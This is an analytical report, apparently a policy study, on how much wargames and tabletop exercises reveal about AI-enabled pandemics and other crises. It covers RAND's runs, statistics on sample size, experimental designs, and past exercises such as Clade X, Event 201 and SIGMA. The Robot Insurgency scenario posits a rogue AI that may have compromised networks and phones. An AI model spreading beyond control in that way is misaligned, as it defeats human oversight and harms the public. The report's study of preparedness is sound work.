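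Some of the agreement among these exercises must come from their similar design. All of them present a pandemic made with AI to people who have agreed to spend time on the subject, and few such people are likely to say that the world is ready for one.

The differences between Viral Uplift and Munich mostly have simple explanations as well. Deterrence came up in Viral Uplift because of the arms race, which the Munich scenario lacked. Munich participants rated managed access highest, while the highest-priority capability in Viral Uplift was surveillance. These rankings don't conflict, because the six options Munich participants judged all concerned the misuse of design tools and did not include surveillance.

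The choice of participants probably explains other differences. RAND's players advised a US President, so they asked what the US government could do. The Munich group came from several countries, and its members worried about fair access for researchers elsewhere. Their preference for letting developers lead may also partly reflect who attended. Almost none of them held a government post, so hardly anyone had the job of defending regulation. A group of health regulators might have objected to companies and universities writing their own rules.

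The worry about harm to science seems to depend least on these choices. It came up in games about an arms race and about terrorists, among people advising one government and people from many countries. But Munich's organisers built it into the task by asking how much useful science each option would hold back, so even this evidence is not entirely independent.

### Ten groups, not 119 people

Viral Uplift had 119 participants, but they played in ten groups, and players in the same group influence each other. If a former official says early on that the real problem is detection, the next five speakers may discuss detection because she did, so their six comments are not independent evidence. For anything that emerges from discussion, it is safer to treat the exercise as ten observations rather than 119.

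The table below shows how much an exercise can establish with different numbers of runs. The calculations are this report's own, not RAND's or NTI's, and assume that organisers draw the groups at random and that no group affects another.

| Exercise | Runs | Chance that all runs miss an issue that one group in ten would raise | If every run raises an issue, the share of all groups that would raise it is at least |
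|---|---|---|---|
| Munich 2025 | 1 | 90% | 5% |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 66% | 47% |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 35% | 74% |
| A longer series | 29 | 5% | 90% |

To get the third column, suppose that a problem is less obvious, so that only one group in ten would think of it. Each run then has a 90% chance of missing it, and the chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The last column gives a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the share of such groups that would raise an issue. If that share were 74%, ten groups in a row would all raise the issue about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A perfect record in ten runs is therefore evidence that roughly three-quarters or more of such groups would raise the issue, but not that nearly all would.

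The real evidence is weaker than this because RAND doesn't draw its groups at random, and the players of Robot Insurgency had more interest in AI than a real cabinet might. The runs may not be fully independent either, because RAND used what it learned from earlier groups to adjust that scenario. If designers revise a scenario to bring out an issue that early groups found interesting, later groups will find it too. RAND has long revised its Day After exercises between runs. Its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise about a conflict with Iran that was run six times in the first half of 1995 "in evolving versions".

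None of this matters much if the aim is to collect ideas. In Robot Insurgency, one group realised that a rogue AI might have compromised everybody's telephones, which is a good point even if no other group ever makes it. One run is enough to show that a problem exists and that intelligent people can overlook it, but it takes many more to show what officials would usually do or which capability they need most. Viral Uplift therefore gives stronger support for considering its four issues than for using its first-place ranking of surveillance to guide spending.

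Girven writes that RAND has conducted 52 runs across nine scenarios, using more than 1,400 hours of players' time, and calls the results a growing empirical base. RAND also plans to look for issues that recur across scenarios, which could help a good deal because a need that appears in a cyberattack, an economic crisis and a pandemic is less likely to come from one writer's choices. But each scenario has been run only about six times on average, and the scenarios share a format, an organiser and a set of headings.

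### Changing one thing at a time

Running the same exercise more often would show more reliably what players say, but not why they say it. If most groups want to restrict AI models, the reason could be the type of attacker, the wording of the prepared options, or the expert's briefing. Researchers can separate these with an experimental wargame, in which they write two versions of a scenario that differ in one respect, randomly assign groups to them, and compare what the groups do. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider make the case for wargames as a source of research data in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022).

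In Viral Uplift, for example, researchers could tell half of the groups that the virus came from a model that a company runs on its own servers, and the other half that it came from a model anyone can download, keeping everything else the same. Before the first run, the researchers would decide what to measure, such as whether a group recommends restricting models. If groups recommended restrictions much more often when a company controlled the model, their answer to the second key issue would depend on whether there was someone to give orders to, and not only on a general view about models and actors.

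The same method could test the request for surveillance. An early-warning system would alert some groups to the outbreak after a few dozen cases, while others would hear of it only after it had spread abroad. If the groups with early news spent the extra time arguing about who was responsible and then recommended much the same things as the others, the country might need to speed up its decisions more than its detection of outbreaks.

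RAND's plans come fairly close to this. Smith and colleagues want to run Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly trace the attack, to see how much that would help. But if all the new groups get the improved version, any difference from the original four could be due to different players or to events since then. RAND could avoid this by keeping the old version in use and tossing a coin before each session to decide which version to run.

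The main drawback is the number of runs needed to measure the effect of changing one thing. Suppose RAND had divided its ten Viral Uplift runs equally between two versions, and four of five groups recommended restricting models in one version but only one of five in the other. Even if the version made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 40% and 80% of groups requires about 23 runs of each version. That is 46 runs in total and, with 12 players a run, about 550 people.

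RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, so 46 runs are feasible, but recruiting 550 senior officials might not be, especially since anyone who plays a second time will know what is coming. Smaller groups would help, because the number of groups matters more than the number of people. Viral Uplift's 119 participants could have formed 23 groups of about five. But five people cannot represent all the departments that would argue in a real Principals Committee.

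An experiment also needs a fixed script. If the facilitator spends an extra 20 minutes on an unexpected idea in one session, that session becomes hard to compare with the others, and the designers can't improve a confusing briefing halfway through. A fixed script would have been a poor way to begin studying AI-enabled pandemics, when nobody knew which factors were worth varying. Now that RAND has four key issues and a ranked need, it has something definite to test.

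## What role-play shows that analysis on paper may miss

Supporters of wargames claim that officials who must reach a decision together in assigned roles will raise points that equally knowledgeable people would leave out of a written study. This claim is specifically about role-play. If the useful ideas come only from the players' expertise, an analyst could interview them instead, and if they come only from discussion, an ordinary workshop would work just as well.

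Taking part may also teach players something that nobody can pass on. Readers of the after-action report get the game's results on paper, so the claim that role-play shows what analysis on paper may miss matters to them only if the organisers learned something by watching.

### What a game is good for

According to a 2007 blog summary, Edward Parson's 1996 book chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?* assessed four uses of games: running experiments, instructing decision makers, encouraging creativity and insight, and integrating knowledge. Parson found games unsuitable for most experiments, mainly because organisers cannot easily repeat them under controlled conditions.

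*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses a scale of uncertainty from another wargaming scholar, John Hanley, to explain which problems suit games. At the bottom are problems with no uncertainty, such as how many vaccine doses fit in a freezer. Next are problems where chance affects the starting conditions or the result of an action in ways statistics can describe. Higher up, the outcome depends on other people's choices, such as whether a rival government shares its data. At the top are problems that nobody understands well enough to describe in any of these ways, sometimes because they depend on the decision makers' own beliefs and values.

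Calculation works better than a game for the lower levels. A game suits the top level because it needs little structure, but Rubel concludes that its results are then loose too. He calls them "indicative", meaning that they point to possibilities and to causes and effects that may be connected. Schwabe likewise writes in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* (1994) that gaming is not a method for finding solutions and that a good game increases understanding.

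Some results of a game are more reliable than others. Rubel points out that players in a game about military command really do command and communicate, even though the battle is imaginary. Researchers can therefore treat the communication as data while distrusting the outcome of the battle. Likewise, if two players in Viral Uplift cannot agree on who has the power to ground flights, their confusion is real even though the virus is invented. But it is evidence only about those two players, who may know less than the officials they are playing.

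### Having to choose

A written study can recommend everything on a list. In August 2026, Axios reported on a RAND study with nine strategies for reducing the risk of AI-enabled bioweapons, and a reader could approve of all nine. A committee that must give the President one recommendation has to find out which of the measures it wants conflict. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, players had to consider whether to keep threat intelligence within a small group of trusted allies or share it widely, including with potential adversaries. A government that starts with a small group can widen it later, but it cannot take back intelligence it has already shared.

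Perla and McGrady (2011) argue in *Why Wargaming Works* that players' responsibility for their decisions matters. Players live through a story instead of reading it, and they have to face the consequences of what they decide. Perla and McGrady call this a "synthetic experience" and expect it to help leaders even in a crisis that differs from the game, because it includes some of the stress that planning on paper seldom produces.

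Perla and McGrady explain how fiction could have such an effect by citing an experiment in which students read about George Washington's election as the first US president. Students who read a suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he had been the first president, as if the story had briefly made them doubt it. They admit that this doesn't prove much, and the students were readers rather than players. Their argument also applies best to very absorbing games, and two hours of light role-play may not be absorbing enough.

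### Other departments, and missing ones

Assigned roles give each player a reason to raise drawbacks that an analyst working alone might forget. In Robot Insurgency, players realised that their emergency measures would have large social and economic side effects, and they asked for estimates. The players' knowledge limits the method, since an analyst playing the Treasury may have only a vague idea of what the Treasury would want.

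A game can also reveal that people do not know who is responsible for what. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally and could not just expect it to arrive. A lawyer could have explained this existing rule in a memo, but might not have known that the agency was unaware of it.

The players in Robot Insurgency wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but had no list of it. Smith and colleagues report that they fell back on the government's list of critical infrastructure sectors. A committee facing an engineered virus might well do the same, but the list would be a poor guide. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a policy study from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that biotechnology is not one of the 16 sectors. Since 2023 the government has classed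 it as a supporting part of health care. The game adds to the study's criticism by showing that officials in a hurry would turn to this list.

### What would not have occurred to the analyst

Schelling argued that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. That is a good reason to involve other people, but it isn't clearly a reason to give them roles. Suppose one specialist in ten would think of a particular problem. An analyst working alone has a 10% chance of including it. In a group of 12 who think independently, the chance that at least one person raises it is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. But the chance is the same if the analyst asks 12 colleagues to comment on a draft.

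Role-play helps here only if playing a role makes people more likely to notice problems. If it doubled each player's chance from 10% to 20%, the group's chance would rise to 93%. But hearing one another's ideas could lower the group's chance. An organiser could test this by giving the same briefing to some people as players and to others as reviewers, then counting the problems each group raises.

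### The first question people ask

A game shows what players choose to ask the expert first, which a study can't show because its author decides the order of the chapters. Those first questions may be the most useful thing for an intelligence agency or a laboratory to know in advance.

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, for example, China announces a $200 billion effort to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) within 12 months. Meanwhile, an American company claims to have built one already and wants the government's immediate support. Girven reports that the need for credible technical verification was a common theme across the six runs. The government would have to know whether the company's claim was true before deciding how to respond, and it could set up a way to check such claims now.

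### Robot Insurgency: who did it?

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected, as Smith and colleagues report.

| Suspected culprit | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act forcefully to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
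| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spreads |

The United States could hardly confront China and cooperate with it at the same time. If a rogue AI was responsible, threatening China would drive away the partner the United States most needed. But if China was responsible, a joint response would give it time and information.

The players could not comfortably wait for proof, and they said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action.

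Participants responded partly by asking for better attribution, including a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. They also turned to "no-regret" steps, whose benefit doesn't depend on who the culprit is, such as protecting military communications and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. Such steps still have downsides. For example, isolating a data centre cuts off its customers.

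Two of the players' other requests would make the original choice less stark. They wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up before any crisis, and flexible ways to deter governments from exploiting a crisis. A government with both might be able to warn China and work with it in the same week.

### The same problem with a virus

An outbreak of unknown origin would probably present the same problem, although this is an inference from Robot Insurgency, not a finding from a virus exercise. For example, a new virus might spread from a foreign city with a large biological laboratory without anyone knowing whether it came from nature, an accident, terrorists or the foreign government.

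| Step | Natural outbreak or accident | Terrorist attack | Attack by the foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share samples and findings with that government | Speeds up treatment | May help to find the group | Shows the attacker what investigators know |
| Threaten that government | It may stop sharing samples | Punishes the wrong party | May deter another attack |
| Treat patients, trace contacts, start work on a vaccine | Helps | Helps | Helps |

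The last row contains the no-regret steps. A calculation with invented scores shows why an uncertain committee might take those steps and postpone the rest. Suppose the only possibilities are an attack by the foreign government, with probability *p*, and an accident. Threatening the government scores +10 if it attacked and −10 if it did not, and cooperating with it scores the reverse. Treating patients while doing neither scores 4 in both cases, rather than 10, because delay does harm.

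The expected score of a threat is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. This is more than the 4 points for holding off only if *p* is above 70%. Cooperation has an expected score of 10 − 20*p*, which is more than 4 only if *p* is below 30%. Between 30% and 70%, the committee does best to hold off. If *p* is 50%, learning the truth would raise the expected score from 4 to 10, so attribution is worth six points.

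A game is one way to find out which options officials would consider, which of them they would see as incompatible, and how bad they would think each mistake was. These things are harder to know than how to do this calculation, which anyone can do at a desk.

A virus would be harder to attribute than the cyberattack in Robot Insurgency, where players learn who was responsible after a week of game time. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that it took nearly 20 years to attribute the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, to a laboratory accident. The FBI did not attribute the 2001 anthrax letters to a suspect until 2008, and the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. A committee could therefore remain between 30% and 70% for the whole pandemic, and no-regret steps would have to make up most of its policy. A designer could study this by leaving the culprit unknown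 in the second turn as well.

### The same subject without role-play

If role-play reveals things that analysis on paper misses, the AI-biology exercises should contain findings that are absent from studies done without role-play. *Deterrence by Resilience* is a good test because it covers many of the same topics. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues based it on research, interviews and meetings with officials, company leaders and scientists.

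| Subject | Exercises | Sherwood-Randall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Highest-priority need in Viral Uplift | A nationwide monitoring system, with a trust fund to pay for it |
| Attribution | Central to the choice of response in Robot Insurgency | A national library of the traces that laboratories leave in engineered DNA |
| Response plans | Playbooks that somebody should write | An existing federal protocol, which Congress should put into law and agencies should rehearse |
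| Biological data | Munich participants mostly rejected controls | A federal office to oversee data and tighter access to the riskiest datasets |
| Security and innovation | A tension that affected players' advice in Viral Uplift | Not competing objectives, although regulation has costs |
| Deterring a rival | Players' advice depended on where they set the thresholds | Attribution and resilience as deterrents, with no threshold for action among the main recommendations |

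In the first three rows, the game and the written analysis mostly agree. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), which followed a public meeting in June, also calls for AI-enabled disease surveillance and better attribution. These conclusions can be reached without a game, but the agreement makes it less likely that they came only from the way RAND wrote its scenarios.

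Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also found a gap in authority and a conflict between departments without role-play, though games are supposed to be especially good at finding both. They report that no single federal authority oversees the protocols for responding to a biological incident. They also report that police want to preserve samples and data as evidence, while health officials want to share them widely so that others can develop treatments. They state the main lesson of Robot Insurgency too, that the kind of response that is possible depends on knowing who was responsible.

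Their study contains much that players could not have produced in two hours. For example, the UN mechanism for investigating the alleged use of chemical and biological weapons has carried out three chemical investigations and no biological ones. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified the laboratory that had engineered a piece of DNA in 81.9% of cases. But such systems can recognise only laboratories in their training data, and laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from the public collections. Players can establish that they want attribution, but they need someone else to tell them how close it is to being possible.

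Only the games produced the findings in the last two rows and the incompatible responses in Robot Insurgency. The players' advice was conditional ("if this is true, do that"), and people disagreed about whether the condition was true. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues had to present a single strategy, so they argue that the infrastructure for innovation also supports security. That may be right in the long run, but an official deciding today whether to suspend a design tool that vaccine researchers are using will still face the tension that Shenk and colleagues report. On biological data, the written study and the exercise contradict each other, though the Munich participants may have been rejecting a broader kind of control.

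The comparison is imperfect because the Belfer study and the exercises involved some of the same people. Elizabeth Cameron, who contributed the study's material on attribution, took part in the 2025 Munich exercise. The study's advisers included Ernest Moniz, who co-chaired that exercise, and Jason Matheny, who has led RAND. The study may therefore reflect lessons they learned in games. It also recommends regular exercises in which agencies rehearse the conflict between police and health officials. Predicting on paper that the two will disagree is easier than predicting which will give way.

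A workshop is a closer comparison with role-play because participants still discuss the problem but don't play roles. In January 2026, RAND and an organisation called Helena brought 22 AI researchers, biosecurity experts, industry leaders and others to Washington for two days. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that small teams developed measures to reduce the risk. Participants identified what each measure depended on, how it might fail and which other goals it would set back, and they drafted preliminary plans that assigned responsibilities.

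The workshop took up about as much participants' time as Viral Uplift did. At seven hours a day, its 22 participants would have spent 308 hours over two days, while Viral Uplift's 119 players spent 238 hours in two-hour sessions. The workshop's participants got further towards usable plans, but they discussed trade-offs without playing roles, so they did not have to advise a President on whether to threaten a rival before the meeting ended.

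But the workshop was also about a different question. Its participants looked for ways to reduce a risk, while RAND's players had to respond to a disaster that had already happened, so it is unsurprising that only the players worried about escalation. A workshop on what the government should do if the virus escaped might have produced much the same argument. Until somebody runs one, the difference could be due to the question rather than the role-play.

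### What the designers put in

A more basic objection is that players' conclusions mostly reflect what designers put into the game. Robot Insurgency hid the culprit, invited players to discuss who it was, and described a government considering military action against suspected states. It is therefore unsurprising that players found attribution important.

Rubel warns that games can produce "valid-looking garbage". One cause is a game artifact, his term for a defect in a game that distorts its causes and effects. For instance, an umpire might look up a battle in the wrong table and spoil every decision that follows. In a tabletop exercise, the expert could misstate the law on quarantine. The group might then spend 20 minutes on a problem that doesn't exist, and the notes would record it as a serious concern about federal powers. Rubel adds that people have little incentive to criticise a game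 in which somebody has invested heavily. Professional wargamers take the danger seriously. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* came out of a long discussion between CNA, a research organisation, and the US Naval War College about how military games fail.

Perla and McGrady distinguish the "presented narrative", which a game's designers write, from the "constructed narrative", which consists of what the players say and decide. In Robot Insurgency, the unknown attacker and the military options belong to the presented narrative. The players' judgment that the best responses ruled each other out, their search for no-regret steps and their wish for a back channel to China appear to belong to the constructed one. On this reading, the game is weak evidence that attribution matters, because the designers chose to make the attacker unknown. It is stronger evidence that officials would want to fight China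 or work with it, and have no plan for finding out in time which to do.

Disagreement among players can be a finding even when the game's designers chose the question, because the designers can't be sure that the players will split over it. If every group had agreed at once on how to treat China, RAND would have learned that the difficulty lay elsewhere. Smith and colleagues note that the judgments players needed to make often showed up as tension or disagreement among them. Analysts writing a policy study usually have to settle such disagreements before they publish, so readers may never learn of them.

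This reply works only if the players actually disagree. A designer can write a disagreement into the script, as Dark Winter's designers partly did with the governor's demand for vaccine, and a player who feels obliged to defend a department may argue for something they don't believe. RAND could check for this by asking players privately after the game whether they still held the view they had argued for.

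Before the first run, the designers could also list every issue, capability and playbook they expect to report, then publish the list with the results. If nearly everything in the after-action report was already on the list, the players mainly confirmed what the designers thought. Anything in the report that wasn't on the list may have come from the role-play.

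## How well exercises have predicted real crises

An idea that surprised a game's designers may still be wrong about the world. One way to check is to compare old exercises with the crises that followed them. An exercise might correctly predict the event, such as which virus appears and when, or weaknesses in the system, such as hospitals running out of masks. Or its players might make the same choices that real leaders later make.

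RAND's stated aim is preparedness, and it does not claim to foresee events. Girven describes its AI exercises as a way to rehearse a response before a crisis. But a rehearsal helps only if the real crisis resembles it in some respects. A government that practises for a vaccine shortage and then runs short of tests has practised for the wrong problem. So even organisers who aren't trying to forecast need to be roughly right about where a response is weak, and probably about how leaders will act.

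### Three exercises before COVID-19

COVID-19 is the best test available, because American organisers held three prominent pandemic exercises in the two years before it.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran Clade X in Washington on 15 May 2018. Ten people prominent in national security or epidemic response acted as the National Security Council. In the scenario, as described in PreventionWeb's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed*, a new respiratory disease appears in Germany and Venezuela, and scientists identify a parainfluenza virus with genetic elements of Nipah, a far deadlier virus. A fringe group that wants to reduce the human population claims to have made and released it, and the authorities confirm this. Within a year, 150 million people die, 15 million of them in the United States.

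In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held an exercise called Crimson Contagion. In its scenario, tourists bring a new influenza virus back from China, it takes hold in Chicago, and 110 million Americans catch it. Local, state and federal officials scramble to carry out policies and buy equipment.

Event 201 was held in New York in October 2019, before a panel of academics, officials and business leaders. In the scenario, a coronavirus jumps from bats to pigs to farmers in Brazil, reaches a city with an international airport and spreads around the world. After 18 months it has killed 65 million people and the global economy is collapsing. Ryan Morhard of the World Economic Forum explained that the world sees up to 200 epidemic events a year, and that the exercise was named for the one that would eventually cause a pandemic.

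Two months after Event 201, China reported an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. In *The Problem with Pandemic Planning*, written for *Nature*, Maxmen and Tollefson (2020) investigated why the United States was so badly prepared after so many exercises. *Scientific American* reprinted the article as *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*. The article came out in August 2020, so it covers only the first months of the pandemic.

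### Warnings that came true

The table compares what went wrong in the real pandemic with what players had faced in the exercises, based mostly on Maxmen and Tollefson's account.

| In the real pandemic | In the exercises |
|---|---|
| Travel bans leaked | The same happened in Clade X, where half of infected people had few or no symptoms |
| Medical equipment ran short | Clade X and Crimson Contagion |
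| Federal and state authorities were disorganised | Leaders gave conflicting messages in Clade X, and disorganisation deepened at every level in Crimson Contagion |
| Countries scrambled for vaccines | Clade X, although its vaccine took more than 20 months |
| US laboratories lacked working tests | Largely overlooked |
| The White House sidelined its own public health agency | Absent |

The official after-action report on Crimson Contagion noted that HHS had neither a clear mandate to lead the federal response to a pandemic nor access to the money to fund it. Officials had this warning in writing within months of needing it.

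Clade X was right about the scramble for vaccines but too pessimistic about how quickly scientists could develop them. Britain began vaccinating its population against COVID-19 in December 2020, less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

The predictions in the first few rows were not especially hard to make. Hospitals had already run short of ventilators in the Denver exercise of 2000, and governors had already quarrelled with the President in Dark Winter. Specialists who had never taken part in a game were giving the same warnings. *Chronicle of a Pandemic Foretold* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020) argued that a lack of warning or of concrete policy options was not to blame for the failure to prepare. Think Global Health likewise found that two decades of preparedness work had repeatedly emphasised many of the problems in the American response.

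But at least one written assessment did worse than the exercises. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index graded 195 countries on more than 100 factors and ranked the United States first for preparedness. President Trump held up a copy at a White House briefing in February 2020. Maxmen and Tollefson point out that Clade X and Crimson Contagion had highlighted government weaknesses that were less apparent in the index. An assessor can give a country credit for excellent laboratories and many experts, but players in an exercise may discover that nobody can coordinate them.

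Even a correct warning can be overlooked in the discussion after an exercise. Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development divides an outbreak into an opening, when a country can still contain a few cases, a middle, and an end, when a vaccine arrives. In the middle, health workers have to test and treat very large numbers of people, and find and quarantine their contacts. Players struggled with this in both Clade X and Crimson Contagion, yet the discussion afterwards concentrated on vaccines. The organisers of Clade X did recommend a national public health system able to manage a pandemic, but it was third on their list of six, and faster vaccines and drugs came first.

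### The tests that did not work

American testing for COVID-19 failed over about three weeks in February 2020. In late January, scientists in several states had begun checking tests for the virus, including one developed by German researchers. The Food and Drug Administration was not ready to authorise these tests, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) insisted that laboratories use its own. The CDC began shipping kits on 6 February, and three days later laboratories reported that the kits didn't work. Some laboratories received permission to use their own tests on 29 February, after the virus had been spreading undetected for weeks.

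Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories had taken part in Crimson Contagion a few months earlier. She told Maxmen and Tollefson that everyone knew laboratory testing was complicated, but that the simulations often overlooked it.

The usual format of a tabletop exercise may explain why. Each turn opens with a count of how many people have the disease. That count would require a great many people to have been tested already, so the briefing rests on an unstated assumption that the tests work.

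A designer could show players only laboratory-confirmed cases. Suppose new cases double every five days, from 50 to 800 a day in 20 days, but laboratories can confirm only 100 a day. The reported figure rises to 100 and stays there, so the outbreak looks under control. Players who relaxed then would be making a mistake that real officials could easily make.

The people who ran the exercises understood the need for tests. On 26 January 2020, before the CDC had shipped any test kits, Thomas Inglesby, whose centre had organised Clade X, published a list of urgent actions that called for very large numbers of reliable diagnostic tests. In this case, an expert writing alone raised a point that a group of exercise players had mostly missed.

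### Leaders who reject advice

Most of the simulations featured confusion among leaders, but Maxmen and Tollefson found none that explored what would happen if the White House sidelined its own public health agency. In March 2020 the CDC stopped giving press briefings. Four of its former directors later wrote that the administration had silenced the agency, revised its guidelines and undermined its authority. A scientist with decades in the public health system compared the country to a car in good working order that goes nowhere if the driver doesn't want to use it.

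A leader who distrusts official experts or has other priorities is easy to imagine, though perhaps no designer could have been expected to script a particular president's conduct. Think Global Health lists high-level political leadership among the needs that preparedness work had stressed for 20 years, yet specialists wrote scenarios in which leaders were trying to follow good advice.

Some of the failures arose outside the White House. The faulty tests came from the CDC itself, and the regulator delayed authorising others.

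Taiwan is the most encouraging example of exercises preparing a government for a real crisis. After SARS killed more than 70 people there in 2003, the government mapped its emergency network and then held outbreak exercises every year. By August 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19. J. Stephen Morrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies attributes much of this success to the annual exercises. But Taiwan had also been through a real epidemic, so its success can't show what exercises achieve without one. Morrison wonders whether simulations alone can persuade policymakers to act.

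### Two coincidences

Event 201 featured a coronavirus two months before a real one appeared. In March 2021, NTI and the Munich Security Conference held an exercise in which terrorists release an engineered strain of monkeypox in the invented country of Brinia. The scenario begins in May 2022, the same month that doctors recognised a real international outbreak of monkeypox, now called mpox. Some people took these similarities as evidence that the organisers had known what was coming.

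A more ordinary explanation for the choice of viruses is that designers pick diseases that specialists already worry about. Coronaviruses had caused SARS in 2003 and MERS a decade later. Monkeypox is related to smallpox, and immunity to both had been falling since countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination. Nigeria had been dealing with a large monkeypox outbreak since 2017.

Organisers also vary the virus from one exercise to the next. The three exercises before COVID-19 featured a parainfluenza virus, an influenza virus and a coronavirus. If an influenza pandemic had started in China in 2020, people would now be calling Crimson Contagion prophetic rather than Event 201.

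The matching month is more surprising, but only in isolation. If a designer sets a story in any of the next 24 months, and a real outbreak of the same disease begins in that period, the chance that the months match is one in 24, or about 4%. But organisers have run dozens of exercises, and people would be just as struck by a match in the country or the type of attacker. With 30 independent chances at a one-in-24 coincidence, the probability of at least one is about 72% (1 − (23/24)³⁰).

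Apart from the virus and the date, the scenarios were mostly wrong. Event 201's outbreak began on Brazilian pig farms and killed 65 million people in 18 months, whereas the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths from the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021. In the monkeypox scenario, terrorists released a strain made to resist vaccines, and about 270 million people died. The real virus was natural, existing vaccines helped against it, and it killed fewer than 200 people in its first year of international spread.

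Neither story was a forecast, because neither came with a probability that others could later check. Someone who wrote a story every year for 20 years about a pandemic starting the following year would have been right only once or twice. That would be a poor record for a forecaster, but the stories might all have been useful. Similarly, the Belfer Center's *Foreseeable Unforeseeables* describes crises of this sort as events whose exact nature and timing analysts could not predict, though they knew that such an event was likely eventually and that the consequences would be severe.

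### SIGMA: a game that foresaw Vietnam

Most of the players in the pandemic exercises were not in charge when the crisis came. In the 1960s, the US military's Joint War Games Agency ran a series of games about Vietnam, called SIGMA, and some of the players were officials who would soon make decisions about the war.

The Pentagon hosted the SIGMA games from 1962 to 1967. The April 1964 game had three teams of about 15 players from government, the military and the intelligence agencies, according to the archive's record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964). The teams made two moves, and umpires used their own judgement to decide the results. Players over the series included National Security Advisor McGeorge Bundy and Generals Curtis LeMay and Earle Wheeler.

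Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the wargames produced similar results even though the scenarios, rules and players changed. The American team repeatedly tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, and it never worked. In the 1962 game, the opposing team explained that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing.

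A war game in late summer 1964 simulated American bombing of North Vietnam a few months before the real campaign began. The team playing North Vietnam, led by Wheeler, responded by sending more troops south. The game ended with the Americans still bombing and the situation in South Vietnam worse than ever. This account comes from Robert H. Johnson, the State Department official who headed the study that included the game, in the Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985).

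The Hoover Institution (2024) adds that the games anticipated a commitment of up to 500,000 American troops, mass discontent at home, and the dates when bombing would begin and marines would land at Da Nang. One game put the landing on 26 February 1965, ten days before it took place on 8 March. That is close, but the players and umpires included people who knew what the government was planning. The forecast of North Vietnam's response is better evidence for the method, because no participant had access to Hanoi's plans.

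SIGMA's reputation also depends partly on which games people cite. Few mention one of the 1966 games, which began from the premise that the war was dwindling towards a communist defeat.

### Why SIGMA changed so little

John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, a senior State Department official, both recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing North Vietnam. In 1964 Ball asked the Secretary of State why the government was considering air attacks there when a recent wargame had shown they would be ineffective.

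Others criticised the method. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought they overemphasised human emotions at the expense of rational calculations of damage. People who object to a game's design usually dislike its result, but they can still be right. In this case the umpires decided how much the bombing achieved, so a sceptic could fairly say that the result only reflected their opinion.

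It is unclear whether President Johnson saw the results. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they went further than McNamara. Robert Johnson said people at the highest levels, probably including the President, had read his study. The study covered more than the game, so both accounts could be true.

The best explanation seems to be that the sceptics had nothing better to offer. Robert Johnson admitted that his committee could not suggest another strategy that might have prevented a communist victory, and policymakers were unwilling to negotiate a settlement that they expected to lead to the same result. At a Hoover Institution event, the historian Mark Moyar similarly argued that the President expected the war to be awful but the alternative to be much worse. Even if a wargame persuades officials that a plan will probably fail, they may go ahead if they think every other plan will fail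 too.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies how games influence foreign policy, warned the same audience against judging a game by whether it predicted the future correctly. She values the SIGMA records because they show how officials reasoned and what they believed. That is sensible for a historian, but someone deciding in 1964 whether to take the results seriously needed to know how often such games were right, which nobody had measured.

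### Testing role-play against other forecasts

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, measured how well role-playing exercises predict real outcomes, though for smaller conflicts. His interest came partly from an episode that resembled the SIGMA war games. When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, a rival company, Contact Energy, had its executives act out how the new competitors would behave. The result was so far from what the executives believed that they ignored it. The role-play turned out to be right, and the executives suffered for having ignored it.

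*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting what people in a conflict will decide. Green used six real conflicts whose outcomes he knew, and disguised most of them so participants would not recognise them. Everyone received the same description and list of possible decisions. Some participants picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, did the same using their expertise. The rest, mostly university students, formed groups and acted out the conflict, and Green counted the decision each group reached as its forecast.

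In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The two sides met, argued and held private discussions for up to about an hour. If they had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, as the law at the time required. In 18 of 22 groups, the students reached the same decision as the real negotiators.

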